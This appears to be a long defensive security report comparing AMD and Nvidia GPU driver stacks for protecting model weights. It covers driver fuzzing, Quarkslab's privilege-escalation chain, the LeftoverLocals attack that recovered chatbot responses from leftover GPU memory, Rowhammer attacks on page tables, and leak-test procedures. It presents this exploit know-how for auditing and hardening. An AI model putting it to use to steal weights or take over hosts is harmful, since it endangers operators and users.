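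With bulk publication, an auditor loses the code's change history. The difference between two releases may include hundreds of unrelated changes, with no explanation of each and no record of who wrote it or who objected.

Mainline Linux provides that record, including for code that Nvidia's own engineers write. Alexandre Courbot of Nvidia posted the *gpu: nova-core* patches (2026), a set of eight changes to a newer Nvidia driver, on public mailing lists. The first makes the driver print a warning if it leaves part of a message from the GSP unread, which strongly suggests a bug. Lyude Paul of Red Hat approved it, and an automated reviewer based on Claude responded in the same thread. AMD's driver changes reach Linux by the same route. A February 2026 entry in the *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/nova-core/driver.rs* records a batch of graphics changes on its way into Linux 7.0, including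 amdgpu support for new hardware.

Mailing list reviewers do not check whether a change could help someone steal model weights, so their approval cannot replace an audit. But a suspicious change has to come with a public explanation, and someone outside the company may question it.

Nvidia's representative confirmed in the forum exchange that the company does not intend to put its open modules into mainline Linux. According to heise's *Nvidia prefers open source Linux kernel drivers from now on*, one technical obstacle is that Nvidia's driver lacks the stable interface to user-space software that Linux expects. Such an interface lets people update the kernel without also updating that software. Modules built from source must run with GSP firmware and user-space components from the corresponding release, according to a README that Debian reproduces.

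This version lock limits what an owner can repair. On the example server, the owner could fix a flaw in the source of release 595.71.05, rebuild the module and keep the matching closed parts. If the flaw were in libcuda or the GSP firmware, the owner would have to wait for Nvidia to fix it, then move the whole driver to a new release and review the new source.

### Nouveau, Nova and NVK

Volunteers and companies have written other drivers for Nvidia hardware. Nouveau is the established community kernel driver in mainline Linux. Nova, written in Rust, is its planned successor for GPUs with a GSP. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* gives Nova's range as Turing and newer GPUs. The Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* describes two parts: nova-core, which deals with the hardware and firmware, and nova-drm, which builds on nova-core.

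Nvidia takes part in Nova, and its employees convened most of the sessions in the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop*. In August 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* that code for Hopper and Blackwell had arrived in Nova, which is progress towards the example server's hardware. One workshop session covered user-space interfaces including CUDA, but the agenda shows only that developers are discussing CUDA.

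Neither Nova nor Nouveau removes the GSP firmware from the list of what must be trusted. Nova depends on the GSP, and Nouveau can load the same GSP-RM firmware. Phoronix reports that developers extract this firmware from Nvidia's own driver package.

NVK is an open-source user-space driver for Vulkan, a standard interface for graphics and general computation. James (2026), in *Open-source Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support*, reports that NVK can run Nvidia's image upscaling by importing prebuilt CUDA binaries. This works only where Nvidia has supplied suitable code for the GPU, and running a CUDA serving program would require much more.

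Nvidia's closed libraries will not run on Nouveau. Before release 560, the company's representative said that running them there was "not currently possible" and did not know whether it would become possible. An owner who replaced Nvidia's modules with Nouveau would therefore lose CUDA and the stack that the example server uses to run the model.

According to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026), the nvdriver project used AI-assisted reverse engineering to write an MIT-licensed replacement for nvidia.ko that runs existing CUDA libraries unmodified. The project lists hardware from Maxwell to Blackwell and Rubin. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?*, based on a reading of the code and bug reports, found that the developers had verified only the older Tesla V100 on physical hardware and had checked the other families in a CPU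 emulator. On one RTX 3090, direct transfers between GPUs needed a patched CUDA library, and direct reads froze the machine.

nvdriver shows that someone other than Nvidia can supply the kernel layer under CUDA. It still needs Nvidia's libraries and firmware, though, so the closed part of the list stays as long as before. For now, an owner of valuable weights would be giving up a driver that Nvidia tests on Blackwell for one that nobody appears to have proven there. Some of the restrictions it removes concern direct transfers between GPUs, which deserve scrutiny on a machine where several customers share accelerators.

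### Licences, and the two servers side by side

The open modules carry the MIT and GPL version 2 licences, so anyone may read, change and redistribute them, but Debian files them under "contrib", its section for free software that depends on something non-free. Debian puts the GSP firmware, packaged as *firmware-nvidia-gsp*, in "non-free-firmware", and the CUDA libraries remain proprietary. These labels do not establish whether a customer may disassemble any of this software. A company planning to do so should check Nvidia's driver licence and the separate CUDA agreement, in the versions supplied with its release, and ask for written permission if they forbid it. As with AMD, a large buyer is more likely to get permission.

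Apart from a few optional packages, the only closed code on the AMD server is firmware. On the Nvidia server, the libraries that load the weights and prepare every calculation with them are also closed. Nvidia has narrowed this gap, mainly in the operating system's kernel, by publishing its kernel modules.

| Layer | AMD server | Nvidia server |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | amdgpu, published | open kernel modules, published |
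| How driver source appears | individual patches, with public review | a snapshot with each release |
| Runtime libraries | HIP and ROCR-Runtime, published | libcuda and libcudart, closed |
| Compiler | AMD's fork of LLVM, published | closed, including the compiler that runs at load time |
| Mathematics libraries | rocBLAS, hipBLASLt and others, published | cuDNN and others, closed |
| Communication between accelerators | RCCL, published | NCCL, published |
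| Main firmware | PSP, MEC, SDMA and others, binary only | GSP, FSP, SEC2 and others, binary only |
| What checks firmware signatures | PSP | FSP, on Hopper |
| What the owner can rebuild | driver and nearly all libraries | kernel modules and NCCL |
| Alternative drivers | tinygrad's AM, which does not support Instinct | Nouveau and Nova, without CUDA; nvdriver, unproven on Blackwell |

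## Testing the open driver code for flaws

AMD and Nvidia both publish the source code of their kernel drivers, so outsiders can test it. It deserves more effort than most code on the machine because it runs with the operating system's full privileges and takes requests from ordinary programs. On Linux, a program opens a device file such as /dev/nvidia0 and sends requests through ioctl, a system call for which each driver defines its own set of requests. Every process that uses the accelerator needs access to the device files.

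If the driver mishandles a request, the sender may be able to take over the kernel. The attacker can then read the memory of every process, including the serving program, and use the driver's own functions to copy weights out of accelerator memory. An intruder who has taken over a serving program such as vLLM can already read its model's weights, so a driver flaw mainly helps them hide or reach other models on the machine. Driver flaws matter most when other software runs beside the model, such as a monitoring agent or another customer's container, which shares the host's kernel.

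*Moneta* (Jung, Jang and colleagues, NDSS 2025) compares the effects of breaking into the user-space libraries, the accelerator and the kernel driver. An attacker who breaks into the libraries has a limited effect on the rest of the system, while one who breaks into the accelerator defeats the separation between programs running there. Breaking into the driver gives the attacker the kernel and potentially the whole machine. An attack can also start on the accelerator and finish in the driver. In GPUBreach, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, the attackers falsified the accelerator's page tables and then used weaknesses in the driver to take control of the host.

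### Fuzzing three drivers with Moneta

Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes or illegal memory accesses. GPU drivers are hard to fuzz. A request is usually valid only after a long series of earlier ones, because it must refer to buffers and other objects that the driver has already created. The driver also depends on responses from a real accelerator, and few testers can afford one for each copy of the test.

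Moneta, the tool that Jung and colleagues built, gets around both problems by starting from a driver that is already at work:

1. The testers run the driver in a virtual machine that has direct use of a real GPU. They start an ordinary workload, either a web page that draws an aquarium or a small program that computes a fractal.
2. At intervals they save the complete state of the virtual machine. They also record the next 200 system calls and the GPU's responses.
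3. They restore a saved state on a server that has no GPU. An emulated GPU answers the driver, following rules derived from the recording.
4. They replace the workload with a program controlled by syzkaller, Google's kernel fuzzer. It inherits the workload's open connection to the driver and sends altered versions of the recorded calls.
5. After each attempt they put the virtual machine back as it was and try again.

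Jung and colleagues compiled the drivers with sanitizers, which are checks that report an illegal memory access when it happens, even if nothing crashes. The compiler needs the source code to insert these checks, so they chose Nvidia's open modules, in release 530.41.03. They also tested amdgpu from Linux 6.8 and Arm's driver for its Mali graphics processors. Each driver ran for 24 hours in 128 parallel instances on a server with 128 processor threads.

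| | Nvidia open modules | amdgpu | Arm Mali driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 925,157 | 225,341 | 83,260 |
| GPUs used for the saved states | GTX 1650 Super, RTX 3060, RTX 4060 Ti | Radeon RX 580 | Mali-G610 |
| Inputs tried in 24 hours | 50.8 million | 28.7 million | 3.4 million |
| Basic blocks reached | 17,115 | 3,879 | 1,748 |
| Basic blocks reached without saved workload states or recorded calls | 7,198 | 3,259 | 1,363 |
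| New bugs | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| CVE numbers | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A basic block is a run of instructions with no branch in it, so the block count measures how much of the code the test ran. A CVE number identifies a flaw listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Two of the Nvidia bugs let a program write past the end of a block of kernel memory. Nvidia rated them high severity and listed code execution, privilege escalation and information disclosure among the possible consequences. Both came from the same arithmetic overflow, which made the driver reserve too little memory. The other three Nvidia bugs were a read past the end of a block and two null-pointer dereferences, in which the kernel tries to use an address that was never set. In amdgpu, the test found two use-after-free bugs, where the kernel keeps using memory it has already released, and one null-pointer dereference. The two Mali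 bugs were invalid bit shifts. Jung and colleagues confirmed every bug on a machine with a real GPU and found no false alarms.

Four of the five Nvidia bugs appeared only when testing began from a saved state, and one of these states came 9,441 system calls into the workload. An auditor who runs an ordinary fuzzer on a freshly loaded Nvidia driver would probably miss them. Each of the three amdgpu bugs needed only two or three calls and no saved state, so a simpler test could have found them.

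### Why five and three do not rank the vendors

Testing found more bugs in Nvidia's driver, but amdgpu had more for its size, at about 13 per million lines versus 5 for Nvidia's. The counts are so small that finding one more bug in either driver would noticeably change the comparison, and the differences between the two tests matter more than the counts.

The Radeon RX 580 is a 2017 consumer card with a much older design than the Instinct accelerators. Jung and colleagues tested only this one AMD card but three generations of Nvidia card, because the Nvidia driver contains a lot of code specific to each generation. Saved states and recordings more than doubled the code they reached in Nvidia's driver but added only 19% in amdgpu. That could mean amdgpu has fewer hard-to-reach paths, or that tests on one old card with two simple workloads reached few of them.

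The AMD test probably missed amdkfd, the part of the driver that matters most here because it receives ROCm's requests. The 225,341 lines cover only the amdgpu directory in the Linux source, and amdkfd has its own directory next to it. For the AMD workloads, Jung and colleagues used Mesa, an open-source graphics library that normally reaches the accelerator through amdgpu's graphics interface. Their compute workload on Nvidia cards went through nvidia-uvm, the module that CUDA programs use, but they ran it on consumer cards, so it did not test Blackwell code paths.

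CVE counts are an even worse way to rank the vendors. Nvidia's five bugs received two CVE numbers and AMD's three received three, while Arm's two received none, although Arm confirmed them.

An owner can repeat the experiment on the example server because Jung and colleagues published their code. The workload should be vLLM with random numbers in place of the private weights, because each saved state contains the virtual machine's entire memory. Someone would have to write descriptions of the driver's requests by hand, as the original team did. A saved state works only with the exact driver and kernel that produced it, so each driver update requires new saved states. The recorded calls can be reused after an update if the driver's interface stays compatible.

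Even if this testing found no flaws, some could remain. Jung and colleagues considered only requests from programs, not attacks from the accelerator or its firmware. They also did not use a detector for data races, which are errors that occur only when two operations overlap in time.

### Quarkslab's two flaws in Nvidia's open modules

People also find driver flaws by studying the code. In June 2025, the French security company Quarkslab reported two bugs in Nvidia's open modules after manually probing the driver's memory requests. Nvidia intends only its own closed libraries to make these requests, but its published source includes the header files that define them, so Quarkslab could write programs that called the driver directly.

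CVE-2025-23300 is a null-pointer dereference in the nvidia-uvm module. When a program asked the module to map a type of memory that belongs to no particular GPU, the driver tried to use a GPU's address without checking that there was one. Linux responds to this error by killing the thread and releasing its temporary memory. The driver had stored a record in that memory and kept a pointer to it in a shared index, so the next operation that searched the index used memory that had already been released. This second bug is CVE-2025-23280.

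Together, the flaws let an unprivileged process read and write kernel memory and become root, the account with full control of the machine. Quarkslab showed this on a ThinkPad laptop with a small Nvidia GPU, running Ubuntu and driver 570.86.15. Other activity on the machine can disrupt the attack, and Quarkslab expects it to fail in most cases under constant heavy load. It also leaves most of the Nvidia driver unusable, so on a serving machine requests would start to hang and somebody would investigate. The published demonstration relied partly on laptop hardware that a rack server would not normally have, though another attacker might not need it. An inference server would therefore have been a better target for this exploit during maintenance than under heavy load.

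The flaws took 113 days to go from report to fix:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | Quarkslab reports both bugs; Nvidia acknowledges the report the same day |
| 14 July | Nvidia cannot reproduce them |
| 28 July | Quarkslab sends a shortened test program, after two further explanations |
| 8 August | Nvidia plans to have fixes ready by mid-January 2026 and asks for a delay in publication |
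| 12 August | Quarkslab keeps to 23 September, with a conditional offer of 30 more days |
| 18 August | Both agree on 23 October |
| 9 October | Nvidia publishes the fixes |
| 14 October | Quarkslab publishes its account |

Quarkslab's deadline appears to have brought the fixes forward by about three months. Anyone else who found the same bugs during the summer could have exploited them on fully updated machines.

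NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for that October lists denial of service as the only consequence of three null-pointer flaws in the Linux driver. One of them, which a user triggers by allocating a specific memory resource, appears to be Quarkslab's. An administrator who ranked these flaws by listed consequence would have put it near the bottom, although it was the first half of a full takeover. The UAE Cyber Security Council's advisory on the same updates rated the use-after-free flaw 7.0 out of 10, which counts as high.

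Nvidia's repair added a check to the function where the null pointer caused trouble, and a safer way to store the record that had outlived its thread. As far as Quarkslab could see, only that function uses the safer method. Other parts of the driver still keep the record in temporary memory, so a future null-pointer bug in any of them might create the same vulnerability, though Quarkslab did not test this.

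Because the driver's source is published, an auditor can search it for every remaining use of the old method, and an owner of the weights who doesn't want to wait can convert them and rebuild the module. An easier precaution is to set Linux to halt the whole machine whenever kernel code fails in this way. A possible theft then becomes an outage, which is worth accepting for valuable weights if other servers can take over the traffic.

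### CUDA de Grâce

A flaw from the same autumn is more relevant to rented accelerators. In *CUDA de Grâce*, a talk at the Hexacon security conference, Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025) of IBM's X-Force offensive research team described an attack on Nvidia's driver in AI cloud services. According to a written summary of the talk, their exploit reliably escaped from a container in a live Microsoft Azure environment and took over the host. On a machine shared by several customers, such an attacker could reach the other customers' data, which for the example server would include the weights.

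The flaw, a race condition that led the kernel to release the same memory twice (a double free), matches CVE-2025-23282. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23282 (GCVE-0-2025-23282)* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's incident response centre, describes a race condition in Nvidia's Linux driver that can lead to code execution, privilege escalation and information disclosure. Nvidia's bulletin gives the same description and classifies the flaw as a double free. The entry also includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which rates the technical impact as total and lists no known exploitation.

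The flaw was probably in both Nvidia's open and proprietary kernel modules because they share their source, although the summary of the talk calls the driver stack proprietary. Moneta's sanitizers were not designed to look for races, which may be one reason a day of fuzzing on 128 threads cannot replace people who read the code. Release 595.71.05 on the example server is newer than the October 2025 updates and should include the fixes for all three flaws.

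Palmiotti and Lovejoy's work and Quarkslab's both concern Nvidia, but that does not show that amdgpu is safer. Researchers have good reason to study the accelerators that most clouds rent out, and flaws in a less popular driver can go unnoticed for longer.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

Quarkslab used Nvidia's published header files to find a way into the kernel, and an attacker could have done the same. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Open and Closed Systems Are Equivalent (That Is, in an Ideal World)* (2005) that under ideal conditions, publishing the source helps attackers and defenders equally.

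The argument starts from a model of software testing in which each hour of testing triggers a particular bug with a small probability p, and developers fix each bug as it appears. The bug survives t hours with a probability of about e^(−pt), so it adds p·e^(−pt) to the chance of a failure in the next hour. A large program has many bugs, some easy to trigger and some extremely hard. Their contributions add up to roughly K/t, where K is a constant for that program, so doubling the testing time roughly halves the rate at which new flaws appear.

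Now suppose that hiding the source makes testers and attackers λ times less productive. If the source is public, an attacker who arrives after t hours of testing finds flaws at the rate K/t. If it is hidden, those t hours achieve only as much as t/λ hours with the source, so more flaws remain, and an attacker with the source would find them at the rate λK/t. But the attacker doesn't have the source either and works λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t. With 1,000 hours of testing and a λ of 10, the hidden program is as buggy as a public one after 100 hours, but the attacker needs ten times as long to find each bug as with the source.

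The assumption that hiding the source slows everyone equally is weak for accelerator drivers, because Nvidia's engineers can always read Nvidia's source. If they do nearly all the testing, hiding the source slows attackers and hardly anyone else. The attacker's rate then falls to K/(λt), and closed code is safer. If outsiders do a lot of the testing, publishing the source is safer. The Moneta and Quarkslab results show that outsiders found serious bugs that Nvidia had shipped, so its own testing was not enough, but they do not show how many bugs Nvidia found before release.

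Publishing the code also adds nothing to t unless someone on the defenders' side reads or tests it. The release of Nvidia's open modules that Jung and colleagues tested has more than 900,000 lines. A company that switches to these modules because they are open, and assumes that others have checked them, contributes no testing and relies on whatever testing others have done.

The model also counts a bug as fixed once it is found. An update came 113 days after Quarkslab's report, and customers then had to install it. Attackers could realistically find the same bug in the meantime. According to Jung and colleagues, the vendors or other researchers had independently found the bugs behind two of Moneta's five CVE numbers at about the same time. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it on servers that have not yet been updated. Comparing two versions of source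 code is easier than comparing two binaries, so open code needs to be updated faster.

Open code has the advantage in repair, since an owner can correct published driver code at once but has to wait for Nvidia to fix libcuda. Anderson's equation leaves out this advantage because it covers only the finding of bugs. It is also of little use for deliberate back doors, whose authors can choose a trigger that random testing will almost never hit. A person reading the source has a better chance of noticing such code than a fuzzer does, though a skilled author can make it look like an ordinary mistake.

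### AI and the cost of reading code

How much a driver gains from being closed depends on λ. For GPU drivers, λ was never large enough to stop people from finding flaws. Chang (2017), working part-time with Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, found 16 vulnerabilities in Nvidia's Windows kernel drivers, whose source Nvidia had not published. Maier and Toepfer's BSOD (2021) fuzzes device drivers in binary form, and Jung and colleagues used it as one point of comparison.

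AI models reduce the cost of an hour of searching, and they probably reduce λ as well. They can look for security flaws by reading source code without running it. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 model had found a previously unknown use-after-free bug in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, CVE-2025-37899, in this way. The flaw involved two connections acting at the same time, the kind of error that Moneta was not set up to detect. In 2026 Linux developers use the same ability defensively. For example, an automated reviewer based on Claude commented on the patches for Nvidia's Nova driver.

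For binaries, the closest case in this field is nvdriver, which its developers wrote with AI-assisted reverse engineering. It shows that AI can help a small project reconstruct how closed CUDA libraries communicate with the kernel. It is of limited use as a measure of λ because Nvidia had already published the source of the module that nvdriver replaces, and because the project aimed to make software work rather than to find security flaws.

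If λ falls towards 1, attackers can examine CUDA's binaries almost as easily as ROCm's source, so secrecy protects Nvidia's libraries less than it used to. Defenders gain the same ability in principle, but the licence may restrict how they look, and they still can't repair the flaws they find in a closed library. Being able to repair flaws matters more when flaws are easier to find, which favours the AMD server.

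As searching for flaws takes less effort, old audits also go out of date faster. A reviewer who found nothing in amdgpu two years ago had weaker tools than an attacker has now. An owner should rerun automated searches on each driver release before installing it, starting with the ioctl handlers that process requests from unprivileged programs. These are in amdkfd on the AMD server, and in nvidia.ko and nvidia-uvm.ko on the Nvidia server.

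### Moving the driver out of the kernel

An owner can also accept that the driver will have flaws and limit what an attacker gains from one. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues moved a GPU driver out of the operating system's kernel and into an ordinary process in *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (CCS security conference, 2025). An attacker who takes over this process does not get the kernel's privileges. The design also limits what malicious code planted in the driver before it reaches the customer can do, even if nobody detects that code.

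Part of the driver had to stay in the kernel. Whoever writes the accelerator's page tables can map any part of main memory into a GPU program's address space and have the program copy it, so Metzger and colleagues left the page-table code in the kernel as a small component for the operating system's vendor to check. This component maps only memory that the kernel has set aside for GPU buffers, and the driver process cannot reach the hardware registers that select the page tables. Small, restricted programs in the kernel acknowledge urgent signals from the GPU, because waking a separate process takes too long.

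The separate driver increased running time by an average of only 7.9% on general computing benchmarks and 5.5% on graphics benchmarks, even though operating-system designers have generally expected this arrangement to be slow. Individual computing benchmarks ranged from 0.1% to 48.2%. The slowdown depends mostly on how often a program hands work to the GPU. Each submission adds a roughly fixed delay, so programs that submit many short jobs slow down the most. A second version used CHERI, a processor design in which hardware enforces the limits of every pointer, so that the driver and its clients could safely share an address space. This reduced the average increase to 6% on computing benchmarks and 5% on graphics benchmarks.

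These figures do not transfer directly to either server. Metzger and colleagues tested an Arm Mali driver on Morello, a research processor, with only one core switched on. They did not test Nvidia or AMD accelerators, whose data-centre drivers are much larger. The ordinary-process version does not depend on CHERI, and its designers expect that others could adapt it to Linux. The overhead might be lower on the example servers, because the user-space libraries can place work in the accelerator's queues without calling the kernel driver each time.

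The design leaves the driver in control of the accelerator, which is a more basic limit for the owner of model weights. Confining the driver stops an attacker from using it to take over the machine, the step Quarkslab demonstrated. But a compromised driver process could probably still start a GPU program in the serving program's address space and read the weights there, even though it could no longer read the rest of host memory. To keep a malicious driver away from the weights, something other than the driver would have to decide which programs may run in that address space.

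An owner can get part of the benefit today by giving each customer a separate virtual machine with its own accelerators. Each virtual machine then runs its own copy of the driver, as it did when Jung and colleagues collected their saved states, so a customer who exploits a flaw in that copy gains control of a kernel that no one else uses. Containers on one host do not have this protection. Giving each customer separate accelerators is less flexible, because a customer with a small model occupies a whole accelerator. Customers who share an accelerator still depend on it to keep their memory apart.

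## Testing for leaks between workloads on one accelerator

Programs that share an accelerator can leak data to each other even if nobody attacks the kernel driver. If the accelerator doesn't erase its memory when one program ends, the next may be able to read what remains. LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a flaw in GPUs from AMD and several other vendors, let an ordinary program follow another user's conversation with a language model. Trail of Bits, the security company that found the flaw, describes it and a test for it in *LeftoverLocals* (2024).

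### How one program read another's memory

A GPU does its arithmetic in many compute units that work in parallel. Each unit has a small, fast store called local memory, which only the threads running in that unit share. The much larger main memory, called global memory, holds the full set of weights. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, or about 5 megabytes in total.

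Programs copy values they need repeatedly from global into local memory. Matrix multiplication libraries, for example, divide large matrices into tiles and keep a few tiles in local memory at a time. When such a program ends, pieces of the weights and of the user's input are still there. The affected GPUs started the next program without erasing them, even if that program belonged to someone else.

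Trail of Bits tested for leaks between workloads with two short programs. The Writer fills local memory with a known value, such as 123. The Listener reserves local memory and, without writing to it, copies its contents into global memory, where the CPU searches for the known value. Both programs run repeatedly, from different user accounts, containers or apps. If the Listener reliably finds the value, the device leaks.

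An attack program can be under ten lines long and needs no special privileges. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes the attack working across containers as well as between processes. The victim is unlikely to notice, because the GPU doesn't log reads of uninitialised memory.

The researchers ran the test on 11 devices from seven vendors:

| Vendor | Result |
|---|---|
| AMD, Apple, Qualcomm | leaked |
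| Imagination | no leak on the device tested, but Google found one on others |
| Arm | some non-zero data, which Arm concluded was not a leak |
| Nvidia | only zeros; Nvidia confirmed that its devices were unaffected |
| Intel | only zeros; no reply from Intel |

### How much of the model leaked

Trail of Bits then attacked a real chat session. The victim ran a public 7-billion-parameter language model on a Radeon RX 7900 XT, using the open-source program llama.cpp. The Listener recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran, which added up to about 181 megabytes per query.

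The attack had two stages. After each of the model's roughly 33 layers, the attacker could collect about 2.5 megabytes of weights and 2.5 megabytes of inputs. The weights totaled about 80 megabytes, enough to identify which public model the victim was using. The attacker could then download the same model.

The second stage used the output layer, the last multiplication before the model chooses its next piece of text. The layer's weights take up about 128 megabytes, but its input is only about 4 kilobytes and fits in local memory. The attacker multiplied the stolen input by the downloaded weights and recovered the text that the victim was reading. A few words were repeated, missing or wrong, but the response was easy to follow. The researchers replaced llama.cpp's multiplication routine with a more conventional one for this test, so results on other serving software could differ.

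The attack leaked users' responses but not the full set of weights. A 7-billion-parameter model at about five bits per parameter takes up more than 4 gigabytes, so 80 megabytes is roughly 2% of it, and less than 0.1% of the example server's 115-gigabyte model. The attack also relied on a public copy of the model, which a private model doesn't have. A company that has fine-tuned a public model is more exposed, because the original output layer may be close enough to the company's own to decode its responses.

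The leak could still threaten weights, because a patient attacker could collect more data over many requests if different tiles remained in local memory each time. Trail of Bits published no measurement of this, so the 80 megabytes leaked by one query is not an upper limit on what many queries could leak.

### What AMD's published source contributed

A test run on hardware found the leak, and AMD's published source seems to have contributed little. The Listener works without knowledge of the driver, and it exposed the same leak on Apple's closed software. Nvidia's GPUs passed, although most of the software above their kernel driver is closed. Trail of Bits still called ROCm's openness a positive development because it permits independent evaluation.

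Source code is more useful for judging a repair. Mesa already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs after each program by launching a second GPU program to erase it, but an attacker's Listener could get into the queue between the two. The GPU has to run the program and the erasure as one uninterruptible step. An auditor who read Mesa's code with this in mind could have noticed the gap without owning an AMD card.

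Open libraries also allow a stopgap. Trail of Bits suggested that every GPU program overwrite its local memory with zeros before it ends, using code that keeps the compiler from removing this apparently pointless step. The owner of the AMD server can add this to rocBLAS and hipBLASLt and rebuild them, though that means changing a lot of highly tuned code. The owner of an Nvidia server could not do the same to cuDNN if a similar leak appeared there.

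### AMD's mitigation is off by default

AMD's remedy, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*, is a new operating mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default, so an administrator has to enable it. AMD rates the flaw as medium severity and expects the mode to reduce performance, mainly where several processes would otherwise run at once. On a server where vLLM is the only program using the accelerators, the slowdown should be small.

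The first updates came in May 2024, about eight months after AMD acknowledged the report. To protect processes on one machine from each other, the MI300X and MI300A need ROCm 6.2.4 or later, and the older MI210 and MI250 need 6.3.1, released in December 2024. Virtual machines that share an accelerator also need updates on the host, which on the MI210 include new firmware from AMD.

AMD last updated this bulletin on 23 February 2026, according to the company's index of security bulletins. A related bulletin, revised the same day, still describes the mode as off by default. It lists no Instinct accelerator newer than the MI300X, so owners of newer ones should ask AMD whether their hardware has the mode and whether it needs the mode.

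AMD's description mentions clearing registers but not local memory. That may only be loose wording, but an owner can run the Listener with the mode on to check whether the mode also clears local memory.

### Leaks from registers and global memory

AMD's related bulletin, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, covers CVE-2024-21969. Registers hold the values that a thread is currently working on. Three researchers at the Technical University of Berlin showed that a malicious graphics program could read pixel data that an earlier program had left in them. The remedy is the same operating mode. AMD describes only leaked pixels, but registers hold fragments of weights during a matrix multiplication, so a model's owner should treat this as a possible leak of weights too.

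The third flaw, CVE-2024-36353, involved global memory, which holds the entire model. AMD explains in *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* that its Linux drivers did not clear this memory sufficiently, so a malicious process could read data left over from another. Such an attack on a serving program might have exposed far more than 80 megabytes. AMD fixed the driver in Linux 6.10.

This fault does not affect the example server. AMD lists the Instinct accelerators from the MI100 to the MI300X as unaffected and believes that products using ROCm are too. It doesn't explain why, but ROCm's memory requests go through amdkfd, whose code an auditor can read to see when it clears memory. Because the fault was in an open driver, an auditor could also have found it by checking each code path that allocates memory for an erasure step.

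Two more flaws were in parts of the accelerator that the driver's source doesn't describe. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that its GPU firmware had not properly cleaned up registers shared between virtual machines, which could let an administrator of one machine reach them from another (CVE-2026-0427). The second flaw, in the isolation of the JPEG decoder's registers, could give a malicious virtual machine or process full access to a victim's data, and AMD scored it 8.8 out of 10 (CVE-2024-36323). AMD's own staff found both. The JPEG fix for the MI300X came out in December 2024, 17 months before the disclosure, so an owner who updated only in response to published bulletins would have run the vulnerable version all that time.

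### Nvidia's record

Academic researchers had earlier shown that Nvidia's GPUs leaked data between processes through several kinds of memory, including local memory. Trail of Bits suggests that this work may be why Nvidia's devices passed the LeftoverLocals test. If so, outside testing improved the security of a closed-source stack.

More recent research on Nvidia concerns Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. The chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and a program can flip bits in neighbouring rows by opening one row many times in quick succession. *GPUHammer* (2025), by a University of Toronto team, was the first paper to demonstrate this on Nvidia GPUs. The team hammered four memory banks on each GPU, for 30 hours per bank. They found eight flipped bits on an RTX A6000 workstation card and none on an A100 data-centre accelerator or a laptop RTX 3080.

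Flipped bits damage data but do not directly reveal it. The team used them to alter a model's weights and reduce its accuracy. An attacker can also use them to steal weights by flipping bits in the page tables. GPUBreach did this to give an ordinary CUDA program access to all of the accelerator's memory. According to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, the researchers demonstrated a leak of language model weights.

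Nvidia responded to GPUHammer by recommending error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025) also relies on ECC for AMD cards with GDDR6, the type of memory in the A6000.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets past error-correcting code (ECC). Memory chips detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh the rows next to them to prevent bit flips, so attackers also open decoy rows for the chip to detect instead. Earlier attacks on GPUs opened the decoys as often as the attacking rows. The new attack opened the attacking rows several times more often and flipped about 7,000 times as many bits on an A6000 as GPUHammer had.

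At that rate, some blocks contain more errors than ECC can repair. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour. The GPU shuts down about 10 milliseconds after such an error, and in that time the attacker's program can use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues obtained root access this way. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for the exploit code, so an owner should assume attackers have it.

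Nobody in this line of work has shown the attack on the accelerators in either example server, which use high-bandwidth memory instead of GDDR6. The A100 also uses high-bandwidth memory, and its clean result in 2025 is mildly reassuring, but that result came from the weaker technique. Lin and colleagues tested only workstation cards with GDDR6, and no AMD GPUs.

### What to read, run and configure

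| Leak | What the source can show | What to run | What to configure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local memory | whether software clears it, and in what order | Writer and Listener | AMD's isolation mode |
| Registers | part of the clearing | a program that reads registers before writing to them | AMD's isolation mode |
| Global memory | whether every allocation path clears it | a version of the Listener for global memory | Linux 6.10 or later |
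| Registers shared by virtual machines | little, because firmware does the clean-up | the register test from two virtual machines | AMD's updated host driver |
| Rowhammer | nothing about the memory chips | error counters; hammering tests take specialists | ECC, IOMMU, no sharing |

An owner can run the local-memory test on either server in an afternoon:

1. Set up two workloads that are separated in the same way as real ones will be, whether by user account, container or virtual machine.
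2. Run the Writer in one and the Listener in the other, and keep many copies of the Listener in the queue, to catch a gap like the one in Mesa.
3. Repeat with a serving program in place of the Writer, running a dummy model whose weights are all one recognisable number.
4. For global memory, fill most of the accelerator with that number, kill the process, and search for the number from a new process.
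5. Repeat everything after each driver or firmware update.

Finding a leak this way proves that it exists, but a clean result applies only to the device and configuration tested. Trail of Bits found no leak on its Imagination device, but Google later found the leak on other Imagination devices.

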